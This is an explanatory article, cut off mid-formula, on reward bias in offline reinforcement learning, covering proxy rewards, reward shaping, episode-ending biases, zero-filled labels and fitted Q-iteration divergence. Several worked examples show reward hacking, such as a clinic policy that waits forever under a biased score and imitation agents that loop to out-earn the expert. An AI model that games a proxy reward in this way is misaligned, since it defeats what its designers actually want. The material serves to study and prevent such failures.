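# Reward bias and reward hacking in offline reinforcement learning

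## Learning from a fixed dataset with a proxy reward

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed set of past records, such as a hospital's treatment histories, a video site's viewing logs or the driving data of a fleet of cars. Each record contains a situation, the decision someone made in it, what happened next, and a number, the reward, that scores the result. The algorithm can't try out decisions as it learns, so it uses only these records to work out a decision rule, or policy, that should collect as much reward as possible in use.

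The reward recorded in the dataset is usually a proxy for what people want, such as minutes watched when the aim is to satisfy viewers. A policy can therefore score well on the proxy and still do badly in use.

The field grew out of the "batch" methods of the early 2000s. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) built on work by Ormoneit and Sen (2002) and turned the problem into a sequence of ordinary regressions. The name "offline" took hold around 2020, when Levine, Kumar and colleagues chose it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* over "batch", which can also describe algorithms that use up one batch of data and then collect another.

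### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its parts with a car and a patient. The state *s* is the situation at a given moment, such as the car's position or the patient's health. The action *a* is the decision-maker's choice, such as a direction to drive in or a drug to prescribe. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action *a* in state *s*, and the reward r(s, a) is the number received immediately for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps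 away by γ², and so on. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state, and its return is the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

In an invented example, a clinic has one patient, who is either unwell or well each day. When the patient is unwell, the doctor can wait or treat. Waiting earns a reward of 1, for a tolerable day, and leaves the patient unwell. Treating earns 0 because the treatment day is miserable, but the patient is well from the next day on, and every well day earns 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, treating at once gives rewards of 0, 2, 2, 2 and so on. The discounted return over the first four days is 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 2, or about 4.88. Over an infinite number of days, the return is 18, compared with 10 for always waiting.

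The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on. If π is "treat whenever the patient is unwell", treating today has a Q-value of 18 and waiting today has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so waiting a day lowers the expected discounted total reward by 0.8.

A policy's occupancy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

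d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over all time steps t.

For the policy that treats at once, the occupancy is 0.1 on the treatment day and 0.9 on the well days. The return is the average reward under the occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, which here gives (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2) / 0.1 = 18, as before. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) uses this relation in its analysis. It implies that an error in the reward for a state-action pair changes a policy's return in proportion to the time the policy spends there, so the error has no effect on the return of a policy that never visits that pair.

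### Value iteration in a known environment

If someone knows P and r, finding the best policy is a matter of computation. The best possible Q-function, Q\*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q\*(s′, a′), where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Value iteration solves the equation by repetition. It starts from any guess, for instance zero everywhere, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and goes round again. In the clinic the passes look like this:

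| Pass | Wait (unwell) | Treat (unwell) | Well day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 5.42 |
| Limit | 17.2 | 18 | 20 |

Each pass extends the calculation one day further ahead. With a horizon of one or two days, waiting seems better. From the third pass on, treatment has the higher value because the calculation includes enough well days to outweigh the bad one. The final policy picks the action with the highest value in each state.

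Every pass shrinks the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. The clinic's values start at zero, so they come within 0.1 of the true values after 51 passes. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of passes needed grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and hardly depends on the number of states, though each pass takes longer with more states.

### When only records exist

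A hospital has a log of tuples (s, a, r, s′), which record state, action, reward and next state, but it does not have P. The behaviour policy is whatever made the decisions in the log, whether physicians, older software or a mixture, and the learner may not know what it was. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the restriction in terms familiar to economists: the analyst receives a fixed log and cannot change the assignments that produced it.

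The Bellman equation still helps because its right-hand side is an average over next states, and each tuple supplies one sample of that average, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains, for the closely related task of valuing a given policy, that regressing such samples on (s, a) estimates the average. Fitted Q-iteration is value iteration with a regression in place of each exact update. Much of the later trouble comes from the maximum, which is taken over every action available in the next state, including actions never taken there in the log.

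An online learner collects data with its latest policy, so if it overrates an action, it soon takes that action, sees a poor result and lowers the estimate. Many "off-policy" algorithms reuse data from earlier policies but also keep collecting new data. In the offline setting, the dataset never grows and the policy doesn't act in the environment until training has ended, so an overestimate can persist throughout training.

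Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions, since a policy must act differently from the recorded behaviour to improve on it. They use a result by Ross and colleagues (2011) to show how much the lack of new data can hurt performance. Suppose every record includes the best action, which is far more than a real log offers, and a policy trained to copy those actions errs in a share ε of states like the recorded ones. Over H steps, the best available upper bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H² × ε. If the learner can instead visit new states under its own policy and get the best action for those too, the bound grows as H × ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the first bound is about 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is about one mistake in total. The bounds differ because a single mistake can carry the policy into states unlike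 any in the records, where the 1% error rate no longer applies and further mistakes follow.

People accept a fixed dataset because experimenting is often too dangerous or expensive. An online algorithm makes its worst decisions early, when it has learned least. Jiang and Xie note that this does no harm in a simulator, but patients, customers and students are hard to simulate, so the algorithm would have to learn in the real environment. Levine and colleagues rule out treating a patient with a partly trained policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a driving company cannot send a possibly unsafe controller back onto the road to gather better data, and that a recommendation service cannot keep showing people bad items to learn what they dislike. Logs of normal operation, by contrast, accumulate without anyone changing how decisions get made. Even where experiments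 are safe, their expense can be reason enough to use existing data. A home robot could practise every dish from scratch, but it might instead learn to make an onion and carrot soup from records of other soups that contained onions or carrots.

### True reward and proxy reward

Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that organisations can easily record behaviour at scale, but finding out how good each outcome was takes a human rater, a simulation or a laboratory test. The reward column of a dataset therefore tends to hold whatever was easy to count. The true reward, written r, is the quantity people want to maximise, and often nobody has measured it. The proxy reward, written r̂ and read "r-hat", is the measurable substitute on which the policy trains.

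Watch time is a familiar proxy for satisfaction. YouTube says its recommendation system relied on clicks until the company noticed, in 2011, that a click did not mean anyone had watched the video. A tennis fan looking for match highlights might first click on several videos of people talking about the match. The company added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told video makers that the system was optimising for a video's contribution to a longer viewing session. But people also sit up late watching random videos and regret it, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trained a model to predict the ratings of everyone who had not answered. The predicted rating is a better proxy than the click, but it is still a proxy. YouTube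 gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, which the company does not want to recommend.

In a second example, the owners of a tutoring program want pupils to understand fractions next year, but they can only record today's quiz score. A program that maximises that score may do so by setting easier questions.

In both examples, r̂ differs from r in a consistent direction. This systematic difference is called reward bias, as distinct from random noise in the labels. A viewer who clicks the wrong star rating by accident adds noise, which a regression over many viewers averages out. Minutes that viewers regret watching always count in a video's favour, so adding more records does not reduce the error.

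### Three sources of failure

A biased reward is the first way in which a policy learned from a fixed dataset can go wrong. Suppose the clinic scores its days by the number of complaints, and patients who are left to wait rarely complain, so a waiting day is logged as 2 instead of 1. Everything else is correct. The algorithm recommends waiting forever because it appears to be worth 20, more than the 18 from treatment, although its true return is 10. The error of 1 in the reward has become an error of 10 in the value. This is the largest increase possible, since Chen and colleagues show that a reward error can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ) in the Q-function. The example is a small case of reward hacking, in which optimising the proxy raises the proxy score while the true reward falls or stays poor. It is also hard to notice, because staff who monitor the policy in use will log 2 a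 day, exactly as predicted. Theoretical guarantees don't protect against this error. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function exactly, so if it is given r̂ instead, the guarantees apply to the return measured in r̂.

Having too little data about an action causes errors even when every reward is correct. If the clinic's doctors always waited, the log contains nothing about treatment, and an algorithm must either exclude treatment and settle for 10 or guess its value. Having only a few records of an action can be as misleading as having none. Chen and colleagues give an example with two options whose average rewards are 1 and 0, where each recorded reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log has one record of the worse option, and the rest are of the better one. Picking the option with the higher recorded average loses at least 0.075 in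 expectation, however long the log is, because the single record is sometimes high by luck. More records of the neglected option would fix this. The failure is also easier to detect early than reward bias, because the measured score falls short of the prediction as soon as the policy is in use.

The two errors need different fixes, and Zhang and colleagues separate them formally. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they bound a policy's shortfall by the sum of two terms. The first depends on the fixed dataset, and more reward labels cannot reduce it. The second depends on how uncertain the reward model is in the states that the best policy would visit, and well-chosen labels reduce it. However, they assume that the labels, though scarce, are true rewards. The second term therefore measures uncertainty about r, and it would shrink just as much if all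 the labels came from a proxy that measured the wrong thing.

The last source of failure is a change in the environment after deployment. Value iteration, with or without a regression inside it, assumes that P and r stay the same over time. Suppose the clinic has a correct reward and ample records of both actions, and adopts the policy of treating at once, which has a return of 18. Then the drug stops working. A doctor who keeps following the policy now gets a reward of 0 every day, for a return of 0, while waiting would still have a return of 10. No check on the old data could have found this fault, because the log was accurate when the clinic made it. The measured score matches the prediction at first and drops later. Sometimes such a change has nothing to do with the policy, as when a new strain of a disease arrives from elsewhere. But if the drug failed because the policy prescribed it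 so widely that resistance spread, the policy caused the change. An environment whose rewards or dynamics respond to the deployed policy is called a performative environment.

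## Choosing the proxy reward and finding its biases

The best time to look for reward bias is before training, when the reward column is easy to change. The checks cover what the proxy measures, whether any adjustment to it changes which policy is best, how episodes end, and what value is used for missing labels.

### What the proxy measures

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies into three kinds and illustrates them with traffic. In the example, a city wants to keep commutes short and limit acceleration, which adds to carbon emissions.

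- **Misweighting:** the proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. If it gives acceleration too little weight, the policy accepts too much pollution for each minute it saves.
- **Ontological misspecification:** the proxy captures the same concept with a different quantity. The city might measure congestion by the average speed of cars instead of the average commute time, although average speed can be high while a few drivers are stuck.
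- **Scope misspecification:** the proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters. If the city measures speed only on highways, a policy can improve the figure by pushing congestion onto local streets.

Watch time is an ontological misspecification because it substitutes minutes watched for satisfaction. The tutoring program's quiz score has too narrow a scope because it covers only today, while the owners care about next year. These categories can overlap. In a simulation of COVID restrictions, Pan and colleagues classify a proxy that omits political costs as ontological, though it could equally be a misweighting that gives those costs a weight of zero.

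The designers can check for misweighting by describing pairs of outcomes that trade one quantity against another, asking people which they prefer, and seeing whether the proxy ranks them the same way. To find an ontological fault, they can measure the true reward on a small sample and study the cases where it differs from the proxy, such as long videos with one-star ratings. To check scope, they can list the people, places and periods that the policy could affect but the proxy leaves out.

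A proxy reward that differs from the true reward does not always do harm. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in simulators, and five led to policies with a lower true reward: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones, and the one with a scope fault. Nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds of fault by danger.

### Changes that leave the best policy the same

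Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every policy's return by that number. If the clinic doubles its rewards, treating at once is worth 36 instead of 18 and always waiting is worth 20 instead of 10, so treating at once is still better. The whole reward must be multiplied, because scaling only one term of a sum changes the terms' relative weights, which can change the ranking.

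Adding a constant *b* to every reward is also harmless if the decisions never end. Every policy then collects *b* at every step, which adds b/(1 − γ) to every return. In the clinic, an extra 1 a day raises both policies' returns by 10, to 28 and 20.

Designers also add bonuses for progress, so that an algorithm needs less time to connect an action with a distant reward. A careless bonus can change the best policy. If the clinic paid 9 points whenever a patient became well, and patients could relapse, a policy might earn more by letting them relapse and treating them again. Potential-based shaping avoids this by taking the bonus back. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which is a guess at how good each state is, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from *s* to s′:

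F(s, a, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the clinic, let the potential be 0 when the patient is unwell and 10 when the patient is well. The reward on the treatment day rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward on every well day falls by 1, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The rewards for treating at once change from 0, 2, 2, 2 and so on to 9, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and the return is still 18. The rewards for waiting don't change, so waiting is still worth 10. But value iteration now ranks treatment above waiting on its first pass, by 9 to 1, instead of on its third.

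*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the sums agree because the shaping subtracts at each step the potential it added at the step before. Over an endless run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no policy can change its starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result in 1999, along with the converse that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the order of the policies stays the same even if the potential is wrong, so a bad guess can slow learning but does not change which policy is best. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) states the classical guarantee for a potential that stays fixed over time. Keeping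 it fixed is easy with a fixed dataset, since the designer can compute the addition once for each record.

### When episodes end

Many tasks end, such as when a robot reaches its goal or a pupil completes a course. Each run from start to end is an episode, and algorithms normally assign zero value to anything after it ends. A policy that ends the episode therefore stops collecting any constant the designer added to the reward.

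Suppose a task has one state and two actions. "Finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and "wait" gives 0 and returns to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth 0. If 0.2 is added to the reward at every step, finishing is worth 1.2 and waiting forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.0, so the best policy never finishes. For a general offset *b*, waiting is better when b / 0.1 exceeds 1 + b, which means *b* is more than about 0.111. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold drops to about 0.0101 because later offsets are discounted less.

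People often introduce such offsets without noticing when they tidy data. They commonly subtract the average from the reward column or shift the column so that its lowest value is zero.

A negative offset causes the opposite problem when the agent can end the episode early. Suppose a task takes five steps and gives a reward of 1 on the last, while an agent that quits on the first step gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, completing the task is worth 0.656. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward at every step makes completion worth about −0.57 and quitting worth −0.3, so the best policy is to quit. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) traces both problems to assigning a value of zero after the episode ends. Compared with continuing, zero is too low if all rewards are positive and too high if all are negative.

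The shaping formula provides the repair. A constant offset *b* is the same as shaping with a potential of −b/(1 − γ) in every state, but in tasks that end, shaping is safe only if every final state has a potential of zero. Setting those potentials to zero adds the whole remaining offset to the reward for the last step. In the example, finishing then earns 1 + 2.0 = 3.0 against 2.0 for waiting, which restores the original gap of 1. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives the general reason, which it takes from Grześ (2017). An episode that ends after *n* steps in state s_n keeps a leftover term of γⁿ × Φ(s_n), which depends on where the policy ends the episode.

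One way designers can test for these faults before training is to add up the rewards around every loop, meaning every sequence of actions that returns to its starting state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses the highest such total to predict whether a policy will avoid or seek the end of an episode, after an analysis of 90 small grid worlds. The rule is exact only without discounting, when a policy can repeat a loop with a positive total for unlimited reward. With discounting, as in the example above, a small positive total may be harmless.

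Designers should test the training software for bias too. *DERAIL* (2020) provides two tasks in which an agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so software with a built-in bias toward ending early does well on the negative task and badly on the positive one. Designers should also check whether the last record of a logged episode marks a real ending or just the point where recording stopped, since only a real ending should be followed by a value of zero.

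### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Researchers have studied these effects most closely in imitation learning, where the algorithm has an expert's demonstrations but no rewards. In the adversarial version, a classifier learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's own. Its output D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, and the policy's reward is a function of D. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed that two common reward functions have a fixed sign. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it encourages the policy to keep the episode going whatever the classifier has learned, while log D is never positive and encourages the policy to end the episode.

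In one example, the expert goes straight from a start state through a middle state to a goal. Stepping back from the middle to the start never appears in the demonstrations, so that step earns about zero. With the positive reward, a discount factor of 0.99 and an ideal classifier, the expert's route earns about 0.77, while stepping back once before finishing earns about 1.06. The policy can therefore earn more reward than the expert without imitating it.

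*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the two faults survival bias and termination bias. It calculates when survival bias makes looping at least as good as finishing, assuming a perfect classifier that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. At the last step, finishing gives a return of 1. If the agent loops instead and takes the expert's action every second step, its return is γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This reaches 1 when γ is about 0.618, and it is 4.7 when γ is 0.9. Most applications use discount factors well above 0.618.

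The bias can also make a poor reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with a classifier that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 for every pair, so the reward was a positive constant. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so it learned to stay up from this constant alone. It reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A robot arm trained with the same positive reward function to reach a block quickly failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

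In any task whose episodes can end, researchers can check the proxy with one extra training run that uses a constant reward instead. If the resulting policy chooses much the same actions as the one trained on the proxy, the proxy's content has contributed little.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to use the demonstrations to learn a reward for the time after an episode ends, rather than assuming that time is worth zero. This solved the robot arm task, but Jena and colleagues found that it works less well when episodes can end in several ways. In one of their grid worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. With the learned ending reward, the agent succeeded in 26% of trials, perhaps because that reward gives every ending the same value, whichever door was opened. The agent succeeded in 97% of trials with the reward they preferred, log D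 − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and in none with the always-positive reward.

Jena and colleagues' result is inconclusive. They tested five small grid worlds with three training runs each, so the formula may have had little chance to fail. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that early in training, when the classifier easily spots the policy's actions, the same formula makes almost every reward negative and the policy learns to end episodes early. All these algorithms collected new data as they learned, but a fixed dataset would not remove the fault, which comes from the rewards and the value assigned to ending an episode.

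### Offsets and unrecorded actions

An offset can affect which policy an algorithm finds from limited data, even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the clinic scores each waiting day as −1, has no records of treatment, and starts all its estimates at zero. The estimate for waiting falls to −1 while the estimate for treatment stays at 0, so the algorithm recommends treatment without any evidence. If the clinic first adds 2 to every reward, the estimate for waiting rises to 10 while the estimate for treatment stays at 0, so the algorithm recommends waiting.

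*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the general effect of adding a constant *b* to every reward. The offset raises all the true Q-values by b/(1 − γ), while a neural network's initial estimates stay near zero. This is equivalent to keeping the old rewards and starting the estimates b/(1 − γ) lower. Training then raises the estimates for recorded actions and leaves those for unrecorded actions low, so a positive offset is a crude form of pessimism. A negative offset makes unrecorded actions look attractive, which helps an online learner explore but harms an offline one. The equivalence is exact for a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A network also changes its estimates for actions it has not seen, so Sun and colleagues have to assume that the estimates for very unfamiliar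 actions stay near zero.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on simulated walking robots with two existing offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL, which already discourage unfamiliar actions. In most tasks they added 8 to every reward. Positive offsets improved the results and negative ones worsened them, but the best offset varied a good deal. With CQL and data from a mediocre policy, Hopper did better with an offset of 1 than with 8, and larger offsets limited its performance. In the same setting, a two-legged walker did better with 50 than with 8. Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the offset.

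The gains may also come from a survival bonus. The argument that an offset leaves the best policy unchanged assumes that the offset accumulates forever, but a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls. A positive offset therefore rewards the robot for staying upright, as in the imitation experiments. The results do not separate this bonus from the effect of pessimism, so they are weak evidence that an offset would help in tasks where the aim is not to prolong the episode.

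### Filling in missing rewards

Offline datasets often lack rewards for many of their records. A robotics group might have a few thousand scored attempts at cutting an onion and a million unscored records of other kitchen work. The unscored records are useful because they show how the kitchen responds to the robot's actions, but fitted Q-iteration needs a reward for every record. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests the simplest way to fill in the missing rewards, which is to give every unscored record a reward of zero, or the lowest reward possible in the task.

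This deliberately biases the reward. If f(s, a) is the share of a state-action pair's records that have true labels and *r* is the true reward, the average reward in the filled dataset is f × r, which is too low by (1 − f) × r. When the labelled records are a random sample of all the records, *f* is the same everywhere, so filling only scales the reward by a positive constant. Uneven labelling can make a better action look worse. For example, an action with a true reward of 1 but labels on only a tenth of its records averages 0.1, which is lower than the average for a fully labelled action with a reward of 0.5.

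Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the return J(π) of the learned policy. The baseline is π_mix, the mixture of policies that produced the combined dataset:

J(π) ≥ J(π_mix) − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement.

With H = 1/(1 − γ) for the effective horizon, the terms are as follows.

- **Reward bias** is H × Σ [d_mix(s, a) − d^π(s, a)] × (1 − f(s, a)) × r(s, a), where d_mix and d^π are the occupancies of the two policies. It is a cost when the learned policy avoids valuable pairs that the zeros have marked down. If the policy visits those pairs more often than the dataset does, the term becomes negative and raises the bound.
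- **Sampling error** is proportional to γ × H² × the average of √(D(s)/n(s)). Here n(s) is the number of records of a state and D(s) measures how far the learned policy departs from π_mix in that state. Unlabelled records reduce this term by raising n(s).
- **Policy improvement** is α × H × D, where D is the average departure and α is the strength of the algorithm's penalty for departing from the data. Copying the data would incur no penalty, so the algorithm departs only if the estimated gain is at least as large as the penalty.

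The trade can be worth making because sampling error grows faster with H than reward bias does. A wrong label adds at most a fixed error at each step, and there are effectively H steps, so reward bias grows in proportion to H. An error in the estimated transitions leads to the wrong next state, which can make the rewards wrong for all the roughly H steps that follow. Such an error can occur at each of H steps, so sampling error grows as H². When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, H rises from 10 to 100, so the limit on reward bias grows tenfold and sampling error grows about a hundredfold.

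However, sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so removing one factor of H requires enough unlabelled records to multiply the data in each state by about H², or 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The main experiments added about 100 unlabelled records for each labelled one, which would cut the sampling error about tenfold. The proof also assumes that every state-action pair appears in the data. Because the baseline is the combined dataset, adding poor records lowers J(π_mix), so the bound does not guarantee a better policy than the labelled records alone would give.

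Yu and colleagues ran tests on Hopper with 10,000 labelled records and about a million unlabelled ones, produced by an expert, a mediocre ("medium") or a random policy. The scores below are averages over ten training runs. The last column gives the scores from training with the true reward on every record, which shows whether a loss is due to the zero rewards or to the added records themselves.

| Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled only | Zeros | Zeros, reweighted | True rewards |
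|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero rewards worked best when the unlabelled records came from a better policy than the labelled ones, even though the zeros were least accurate there. The algorithm stays close to its data, so it benefits from good behaviour in the records whatever their labels. A test on four robot tasks, opening and closing a door and a drawer, supports this explanation. When 90% of the unlabelled records showed a success and were therefore mislabelled, the policies succeeded 57% of the time on average. The success rate fell to 21% when only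 5% of the records showed a success, although almost all the labels were then correct.

The method failed in two of the seven Hopper settings, for different reasons. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the score fell from 28.7 to 9.9, whereas true rewards would have raised it to 38.9, so the zero labels caused the drop. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, the score fell from 77.1 to 64.8, which contradicts Yu and colleagues' count of this setting as a success for the zeros. True rewards gave 64.6, so this drop came from mixing in mediocre records, not from the wrong labels.

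Labelling the unlabelled records with zero reward also did badly when there were few of them. With 10,000 random labelled records and 10,000 expert unlabelled ones, zero rewards scored 10.0 and true rewards scored 71.9. In the door-opening task, training on a large and varied labelled dataset gave a success rate of 14.8%, which fell to 0% when the zero-labelled records were added. On three walker tasks with rewards at every step, adding zero-labelled records gave an average score of 797, compared with 927 for the labelled data alone, mostly because of a lower score in jumping.

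The reweighted version gives more weight to unlabelled records whose estimated value is high compared with that of the labelled ones. It beat labelled data alone in all seven Hopper settings, raised the door-opening rate to 30% and averaged 1,029 on the walker. It still performed poorly with only 10,000 unlabelled records, scoring 10.1.

Later methods replace the zero with a cautious estimate. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower bound on the reward function, and Zhang and colleagues likewise fit a deliberately low reward model to the labelled records. Zero is the most extreme choice, since no reward can be lower. Before settling on it, a designer can label a few hundred of the unlabelled records at random to see how many of the zeros would be wrong and whether the wrong ones cluster on particular actions.

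## Running fitted Q-iteration: when it converges, and to what

Once every record has a reward, the designer can train a policy on the log with fitted Q-iteration, which solves a series of regressions. The method can fail even when the rewards are correct and records are plentiful. If the rewards are biased, it can enlarge the bias far beyond what exact value iteration would produce.

### The algorithm

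Fitted Q-iteration takes a log of records (s, a, r̂, s′), a discount factor γ and a function class, which is the set of Q-functions that the regression can produce. The class might be all tables with one entry per state-action pair, all weighted sums of some chosen features, or all neural networks of a certain shape.

1. Set the first estimate, Q₀, to zero everywhere.
2. For each record, compute a target y = r̂ + γ × max Qₖ(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. If the record ends an episode, the target is just r̂.
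3. Find the function in the class that best predicts the targets from (s, a), meaning the one with the smallest average of (Q(s, a) − y)² over the records. This is Qₖ₊₁.
4. Return to step 2 with the new estimate, and stop after K rounds.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest value under the final estimate.

Each round uses the same records, but the targets change because they contain the latest estimate. When the estimate is stored in a table and the records include both actions, the clinic's targets for treatment in the first three rounds are 0, 1.8 and 3.42, the same values that exact value iteration gave.

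A variant called fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of one fixed policy. It replaces the maximum in step 2 with the estimated value of the action the policy would take in s′. Jiang and Xie point out that running it for K rounds is equivalent to estimating the return over K steps, so stopping early leaves out only the later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards after step 50 make up at most 0.5% of the largest possible return.

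### Why exact updates converge

Let T be the exact Bellman update, which is one pass of value iteration. Suppose the largest difference between two Q-functions at any state-action pair is D. Applying T to both adds the same rewards to each, so the rewards cancel in the difference. In each next state, the two maxima differ by at most D, because changing every entry by at most D cannot change the highest entry by more than D. Averaging over next states keeps the difference at most D, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so the updated functions differ by at most γ × D.

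An update that shrinks differences in this way is a contraction. T does not change the best Q-function, Q\*, so after k rounds an estimate's largest error relative to Q\* is at most γᵏ times what it was at the start. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this bound for both value iteration and policy iteration, a related method that alternates between valuing a policy and improving it. The argument also works for a fixed policy.

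This proof measures error by its largest value at any state-action pair. A regression minimises the average squared error over the records, so pairs with many records count for more. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) attributes the instability of fitted methods to this mismatch. The Bellman update never increases the largest difference between two Q-functions, but it can increase the average difference. Regression onto a convex class, such as all weighted sums of some features, can increase the largest difference but never the average one, so alternating the two steps can increase both.

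### The two-state example

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a small example of this with two states and a fixed policy. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The learner estimates each state's value as a weight *w* times a single feature, which equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Its estimates are therefore *w* and 2*w*, which are exact when *w* = 0.

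With a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1, the estimates are 1 and 2. Both states lead to state 2, so both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. No weight can fit both targets, because the second estimate is always twice the first. If half the records come from each state, the regression gives a weight of 1.08, and the estimates become 1.08 and 2.16. The Bellman update reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.8, but the regression raises it to 2.16. The update raises the root-mean-square error over the records from 1.58 to 1.80, and the regression lowers it only to 1.71. Every later round multiplies the weight by 1.08, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200.

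For a general share *p* of records from state 1, the regression minimises

p × (w − y)² + (1 − p) × (2w − y)², where y = γ × 2wₖ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

wₖ₊₁ = γ × (4 − 2p) / (4 − 3p) × wₖ.

The denominator is the average squared feature in the records. The numerator is the average product of each record's feature and the next state's feature. With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is below 1 only if *p* is below 1/3.

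Adding data can therefore make the method diverge. A log with 100 records of state 1 and 900 of state 2 has *p* = 0.1, and the method converges. If someone adds 400 accurate records of state 1, *p* rises to 0.36 and the method diverges. The policy spends nearly all its time in state 2, so the added records move the data away from the policy's occupancy. Jiang and Xie stress that the example diverges even with unlimited data, exact regression and a single feature that represents the true value perfectly.

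### Bellman completeness

The regression did harm because the function class could not represent the targets 1.8 and 1.8. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that, for every function *f* in the class F, the updated function Tf is also in F. With enough data, the regression then reproduces each exact update, and the method keeps the contraction property of T. Completeness is stronger than realisability, which only requires F to contain the Q-function the learner is looking for. The two-state example satisfies realisability but not completeness.

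The inherent Bellman error measures how badly a class fails the condition. The definition in Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, is

I(F) = sup over f in F of [ inf over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖ ],

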